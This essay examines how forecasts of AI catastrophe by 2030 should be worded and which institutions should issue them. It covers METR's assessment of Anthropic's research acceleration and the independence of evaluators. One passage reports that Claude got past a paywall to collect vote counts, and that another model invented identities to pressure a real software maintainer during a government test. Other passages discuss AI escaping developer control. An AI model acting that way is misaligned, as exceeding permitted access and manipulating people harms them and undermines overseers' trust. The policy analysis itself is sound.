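Jacob Coxon wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) points out that predicting AI will have dangerous abilities by 2030 is different from predicting that companies will deploy it, that safeguards will fail and that everyone will die, so each of these predictions needs its own argument.

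A forecaster could give each step a probability. Suppose, for illustration, there is a 50% chance that AI will be able to do AI research without people early enough for the later steps to happen by the end of 2030. If that happens, there is a 40% chance that it will pursue aims its developers can't correct. If that happens too, there is a 25% chance that it will kill most people before the deadline. Multiplying the three gives a 5% chance that AI will kill most people in this way by the end of 2030.

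This works only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Someone estimating how likely AI in general is to be uncontrollable might say 20% instead of 40%, because weaker systems are easier to control. Using that number would wrongly halve the result to 2.5%. Davila Montenegro warns about this kind of mistake when uncertainties are linked.

The forecaster can also decide in advance how a sign would change the estimate. Suppose an AI completing a month-long research project without help by the end of 2027 is 80% likely if the catastrophe is coming by 2030, and 40% likely if it isn't. Seeing the sign would double the odds of catastrophe and raise the estimate from 5% to about 10%. Not seeing it would lower the estimate to about 2%. The full warning might read:

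> We think there is about a 5% chance that AI systems acting against their developers' wishes will kill more than half of all people by 31 December 2030. Our individual estimates range from 1% to 15%. We have low confidence in these numbers because nobody has observed the later steps that would lead to this outcome. Our estimates assume no new limits on AI development. If companies had to pass independent safety tests before letting AI build its successors, our estimate would be about 1%. If no AI has completed a month-long research project without human help by the end of 2027, we will lower our estimate to about 2%. If one has, we will raise it to about 10%. We will publish the result in January 2028.

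Readers now know the event, the deadline and what would change the forecasters' minds. The earlier phrase, "the end of the decade", could have meant 2029 or 2030. The new version also refers to the deaths of more than half of all people, so survivors could check the forecast. An official can compare the 5% estimate with the cost of a precaution and see how much the forecasters expect testing to help.

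But the warning is now well over a hundred words long, and few people would repeat it to a friend. It also no longer includes Coxon's claim about what his colleagues privately believed, which was news in itself. And 5% may sound reassuring, just as some students left the roads unsalted when told the chance of frost was 20%. The forecasters could add that a 5% chance of losing four billion people is an average loss of 200 million. They could also write their own headline: "One in 20 chance that AI kills most people by 2030 without new safeguards, forecasters estimate." This keeps the number, the date, the condition and most of the urgency.

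### Do extinction probabilities mean anything?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no past cases or tested theory to use, so they rely on personal judgement. Expressing that judgement as a number makes it look more precise than it is.

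Davila Montenegro replies that researchers can still study how a disaster might happen, test parts of the argument and ask experts for their judgements. But he doesn't treat those judgements as measurements of the actual risk. Many of the 2,778 AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a meaningful chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, and he thinks this documents only their concern.

Under the cost-loss rule, a government that refuses a precaution is acting as if the risk were too small to justify it, even if no one states a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case when they object to policies that depend on the exact figure. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median estimate of extinction from any cause by 2100 was about 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. Estimates this far apart can't support a policy that makes sense at 5% but not at 2%. The dispute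 doesn't need to be settled for a precaution that is worthwhile even at 1%, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that people with very different estimates can support.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February, is cautious. By Davila Montenegro's account, the experts describe wide disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of AI and treat the timing as uncertain. They also note gaps in the evidence and say that preparations may have to begin early. They define the relevant abilities by what systems do, which avoids a dispute over whether machines have feelings. Governments with different views can accept this wording, but it doesn't help an official decide whether a particular precaution is worth taking. The experts could keep the neutral text and add an appendix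 with their individual estimates.

### Lost hedges and late warnings

Even a careful hedge may be left out of a headline. The WMD Commission found that the headlines in the president's daily briefings on Iraq left no room for doubt. Davila Montenegro asks editors to keep words like "could" in headlines, but "could" is easy to drop and hardly limits the claim. A hedge is more likely to be kept if forecasters put the probability and the main condition in the sentence that people are most likely to quote, and use that same sentence in the summary and the press release. They should also avoid titles that name a single year, such as *AI 2027*.

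A forecaster can also hedge a warning so heavily that no outcome would count against it. Scenarios without probabilities, such as the International Energy Agency's wide range of cases, come close to this. Adding probabilities only partly solves the problem, since a single outcome can't refute a 5% forecast. The rewritten warning therefore includes a prediction that people can check in 2027 and a promise to change the estimate whether or not the prediction comes true. Forecasters who add new conditions after a miss should still count it as a miss.

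The most serious objection to careful wording is that it may delay action. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, quotes an intelligence analyst who argued that anyone who waits to be confident before warning "will have waited too long". This is a good reason to publish early with a low probability and an honest statement of confidence, but not to leave out the doubts. Davila Montenegro thinks a credible account of how severe harm could happen can justify precautions, such as independent testing, before anyone has a precise probability.

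How uncertain a warning can be and still justify action depends on the action proposed. Independent tests of a new model are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent, so even a small probability of that harm justifies them. A long worldwide ban on more capable AI would be a far greater burden and could delay medical advances, so it needs a stronger case. In 2002 the proposed precaution was war with Iraq, and Congress voted on it after the CIA had removed many of the doubts from the public version of the evidence.

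## Where AI risk warnings could be housed

When the CIA removed the doubts from the public estimate on Iraq, it was working for a president who was making the case for war. AI forecasters also depend on employers, funders and suppliers of data, who may want a warning to be stronger or weaker. Five kinds of body could issue such warnings, and they differ in who controls them and how much information they can access.

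| Home | Who appoints the authors | Who pays | Who can close it | What evidence it can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature's office | Legislators, or an institute they hire | The legislature | The legislature | Published work, interviews, anything companies volunteer |
| Government institute | A minister or department | Taxpayers | Usually the minister | Secret intelligence, and unreleased models if companies agree |
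| International panel | Governments, or a chair they chose | Governments or the UN | The governments that set it up | Mostly published research |
| Independent non-profit | Its own directors | Donors and grant-makers | Its directors, or donors who stop giving | Public data, and internal data if a company agrees |
| AI company | Its executives | Investors and customers | Its executives | Everything the company has |

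None of the five normally has to grade its past claims. The Forecasting Research Institute scored its 2022 tournament voluntarily, and the AI Futures Project did the same with *AI 2027*. A law or a grant agreement could require grading.

### Offices that serve a legislature

Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, but several European parliaments have kept similar offices. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology began in 1989 with private money, and Parliament took over the funding a few years later. A board of MPs, peers and outside experts oversees it. Its best-known product is a briefing of about four pages that sets out the evidence without making recommendations. The briefings are fairly quick to write and any member can use them, which avoids two weaknesses that hurt the American office.

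The German Bundestag hires a research institute in Karlsruhe to run its technology assessment office, which opened in 1990. Each party group names a member to help choose the topics, and these members try to agree, so the opposition has a say in what the office studies. The minority party in Congress had a similar say through the American office's two-party board. But European offices can lose their funding too. Denmark's government stopped paying for its Board of Technology more than a decade ago, and the board is now a private foundation.

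A report is harder to dismiss as partisan when rival parties have agreed on the question it addresses, which is a strong reason to put AI warnings in such an office. But neither the British nor the German office can make an American company open its files. Congressional committees can subpoena documents, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Congress has the most power over AI companies of the three legislatures, but it closed its office.

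### Government institutes

In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. Both governments changed their institute's name and remit in 2025, though neither change followed a failed forecast. In February Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security, leaving out bias and free speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and added the tasks of assessing foreign models and resisting foreign rules that might burden American companies.

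Both institutes still exist, and both have tested models before release under voluntary agreements. They are well placed to warn because they can combine those tests with secret intelligence about weapons and hacking, then take a warning straight to the officials who could act on it. But no law created either body, so a minister can change its job again. The European Commission's AI Office is better protected, because the EU's AI Act lets it demand documents and test general-purpose models itself.

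*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

### The end of Global Trends

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, eliminated the Strategic Futures Group, the government office that wrote a public report called Global Trends. Intelligence analysts had published an edition every four or five years since 1997, looking 15 to 20 years ahead. Her office's website had said the report's goal was "not to offer a specific prediction" but to help people prepare for several possible futures. Gabbard also cancelled the next edition, which was already in draft.

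ODNI's *Fact Sheet* justifies the changes mainly by alleging that the draft broke professional standards of analysis and that its authors were pushing an agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". The first charge would be serious if true, because the agencies' own rules forbid analysts to let a preferred policy affect their judgements. But the fact sheet gives no example, and nobody outside can check the charge without the draft. The second isn't a fault in analysis, since an honest look at the next 20 years may well conflict with a president's priorities.

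SAN's *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* says former officials suspected that the real problem was the reports' treatment of climate change as a threat while the administration was promoting fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the reports had a political agenda, though some of them were produced under a president he had served. The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* argues that hardly anything else the agencies produce was so detached from current policy debates. It credits earlier editions with raising the possibility of pandemics and increased migration.

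Under Gabbard, ODNI still publishes its *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* because a 2020 law requires it. The 2026 assessment has a section on AI but looks mainly at the next year. A legal requirement therefore seems to give a report some protection inside the executive branch, though the Office of Technology Assessment was also established by law and closed when it lost its funding. Rebuilding would also be slow. SAN points out that each edition took months of work under one administration so that it could appear early in the next.

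Some former forecasters from the National Intelligence Council, which housed the closed group, publish an annual list of risks at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. *Top 10 Global Risks* discusses fears of "a rogue America out to destroy itself", a phrase no serving official could safely publish. But the writers no longer have access to secret intelligence, and anyone who already thought the closed group was partisan would see that phrase as confirmation.

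### International panels

At a British summit in November 2023, governments agreed to commission what became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about 30 countries nominate advisers, and the British institute provides the secretariat. The advisers comment on drafts, but the experts writing the report decide what goes in. On the climate panel, governments approve the summary line by line. Bengio's team can work faster without that step, but governments find it easier to ignore a text they never approved.

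The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Each year, the panel is supposed to summarize the evidence on non-military AI only, without prescribing policy.

Countries with no leading AI company have good reason to prefer a panel, because their own scientists help write its assessment and neither a company nor a foreign ministry controls it. But both panels rely mostly on published research, while companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all. Mowshowitz argues that anyone who looked only at released models in 2026 could still claim that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. Data on unreleased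 models made that claim untenable, and METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, had seen them.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Non-profits can publish without a minister's approval and admit mistakes without embarrassing a government, but they still need sources of money and data. Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute have relied heavily on grants, and mostly use public data, surveys and their own tests. Even their own tests can cause trouble when a company funds them. OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems and had access to most of them. Epoch AI did not disclose this until December 2024, and its leaders later admitted that they should have been more open.

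METR has had much more access to the companies. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and also works with the British institute and the European AI Office. Donations fund its work. It takes no fees from AI companies but accepts free use of their models.

METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks to its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The staff held about 15 interviews and looked at scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, headcount and forecasts of a future model's performance, according to Mowshowitz and to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

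METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which a computer can usually grade. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The team confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but was not unanimous about the overall rate.

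METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the speed-up at "about twice", partly because of evidence METR couldn't publish. The public figures alone could support a small speed-up or a very large one. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR reported that it had found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back, which may be its most worrying finding and is among the hardest for anyone else to check.

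METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether METR's conclusions depended on them. It printed a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, whereas the CIA's public paper on Iraq had no such table.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version of its report. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator in that version and said that the public report overall understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models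 Anthropic had in July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The terms had been tighter weeks earlier. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing that time, but the three METR researchers had seen only its internal risk report. METR had access to far more material in November, though readers could see less of what mattered to METR.

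Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a good argument if speed is the danger, because a fully open report could increase the risk it measures. The redactions also protect Anthropic's business. A government institute or a congressional committee could read the full version in private and say publicly whether each redaction was necessary.

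### Can METR be independent?

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those people. SE Gyges adds that METR has about 35 employees against Anthropic's thousands, and that the free tokens it receives are worth a lot of money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but Anthropic can send its evaluators away, which a bank can't do with its supervisors.

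The November assessment shows signs of this weakness. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticizing redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

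METR has still published criticism that Anthropic can't have welcomed. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's evidence on automated research did not support its conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR published its original review alongside a version that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections, which a reviewer reluctant to criticize the company probably would not have done. However, in both May and November METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, so its independence will face a harder test when the two disagree about that risk.

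Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. It also announces work with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, so METR will not be the only outside evaluator. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

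That last rule could exclude private worries like the one Jacob Coxon made public when he resigned from Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because nobody has agreed how to measure whether a model would undermine human control. More access alone won't solve this problem. An accountant can certify a company's books in private because the rules of accounting are public and settled. Without such rules, an evaluator's verdict is an expert opinion, and other experts need to see the evidence to judge it. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports similar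 doubts about the science as well as about independence.

### Are companies' warnings marketing?

AI companies also warn the public directly, and critics often call those warnings advertising, because a product that might endanger the world sounds powerful and therefore worth buying. Strict rules would also be easier for a rich company to follow than for a small rival. The timing in 2026 looked suspicious too, because Amodei urged the industry to slow down on 12 September while his company was preparing what could be the largest share offering in history. According to Chan and Huamani, METR was inside the company at the time and found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

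Companies can reply that they know things nobody else does. Every other option in the table depends on them for evidence about unreleased models. Outsiders were also further off than Anthropic about the speed of research. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Several weeks before METR published, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. This supports listening to insiders about how fast AI is improving, though it doesn't make them right about extinction.

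Some insiders have also warned at a cost to themselves, as Coxon did when he gave up his shares. Companies sometimes disclose things that make their products look bad. Bot Mutiny lists Anthropic's admissions that Claude got past a paywall in Georgia to collect vote counts, and that another model invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer during a British government test.

How much weight a company's warning deserves depends partly on how likely the company would be to issue it if the danger were small. Suppose a company would give a general warning 90% of the time if the danger were serious and 60% of the time if it weren't, because the publicity is useful either way. The warning then multiplies the odds of serious danger by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Suppose also that the company would announce it had crossed a costly safety threshold 50% of the time if it had and 2% of the time if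 it hadn't. That announcement multiplies the odds that it crossed the threshold by 25. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a specific, costly admission deserves more weight than a general warning.

METR found that Anthropic's August report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which is the opposite of what we would expect if its warnings were only marketing. The company's incentives probably depend on the kind of statement. Talk of a distant danger can attract attention and investors, while a finding that a model has crossed a threshold today may create work or delay a product. Readers therefore have reason to suspect exaggeration in a company's general warnings and understatement in its specific ones.

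A company's own report can still be valuable because its writers can look at anything. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's unreleased models and lists reasons it might be wrong, such as models having stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. However, the company can overrule the people who wrote it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can order an outside review, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August edition.

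### One authoritative body or several

Governments find it easier to act on a single report, because a treaty or law needs a specific text to refer to. If there are several reports, politicians can quote whichever suits their position. For example, supporters of more drilling can cite OPEC's oil forecasts, while opponents can cite the International Energy Agency's. Companies are also more likely to share secrets with one trusted body than with several. Few people can evaluate an advanced model, so dividing them among rival bodies could leave every team too small.

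One argument for having rival warning bodies is that officials can catch more real dangers and act on fewer false alarms than they would with a single body. Suppose a body has a 70% chance of noticing a real danger and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm. With three such bodies working independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one notices the danger, but a 27% chance that at least one raises a false alarm. If officials wait until two of the three agree, they catch 78% of real dangers and have less than a 3% chance of acting on a false alarm.

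Three bodies issuing AI risk warnings are much more useful than one only if they make their mistakes independently. If all three get their data from Anthropic, and Anthropic leaves out the same file each time, the second and third reports add very little. The same is true if one foundation funds all three, or if their staff share an office and friends. A university group that distrusts METR's methods would add more than another non-profit staffed by former METR employees.

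Several competing bodies are also harder to silence than one. Gabbard could end Global Trends with one decision, but she couldn't end the Stimson Center's list. A body with one dominant funder is similarly vulnerable, as the US threat to leave the International Energy Agency showed. For AI, several bodies seem better than one while the methods are unsettled. They could at least agree on definitions, so that their estimates refer to the same event and the same deadline.

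### Forecasts with and without advocacy

People who think AI has a 5% chance of killing most of humanity can hardly be expected to publish that estimate without also calling for action. They may understand the possible remedies better than anyone else, and a forecast without a demand is easy to ignore. Coxon combined a forecast with a demand and reached an enormous audience. The Office of Technology Assessment kept forecasts separate from demands for most of its existence, and few people defended it when it needed support.

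When one organization both forecasts AI risk and campaigns about it, the campaign depends on the forecast staying frightening. If new evidence halves the risk, an independent forecaster can revise the number without losing anything, but a campaigner may lose donors and allies. Combining the roles also gives the campaign's opponents an excuse to dismiss the forecast.

Keeping forecasts separate from advocacy does not always prevent accusations of bias. Global Trends identified problems and left the solutions to others, but Gabbard still accused it of pushing an agenda. When a subject is partisan, describing a danger can look like taking a side. AI was not yet a partisan subject in 2026, since politicians in both American parties had expressed alarm about it, so the separation could still offer some protection.

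Personal views are hard to keep separate from an institution's, even for people who try. Cotra writes about AI policy on a personal site and said in the September essay that the views were not METR's. In November, METR wrote in its official review only that it was plausible the July models had crossed an early-warning threshold. Cotra wrote separately that Anthropic seemed to have crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" by then. Mowshowitz quoted that judgement with "METR" in brackets after Cotra's name, directly below a statement from METR.
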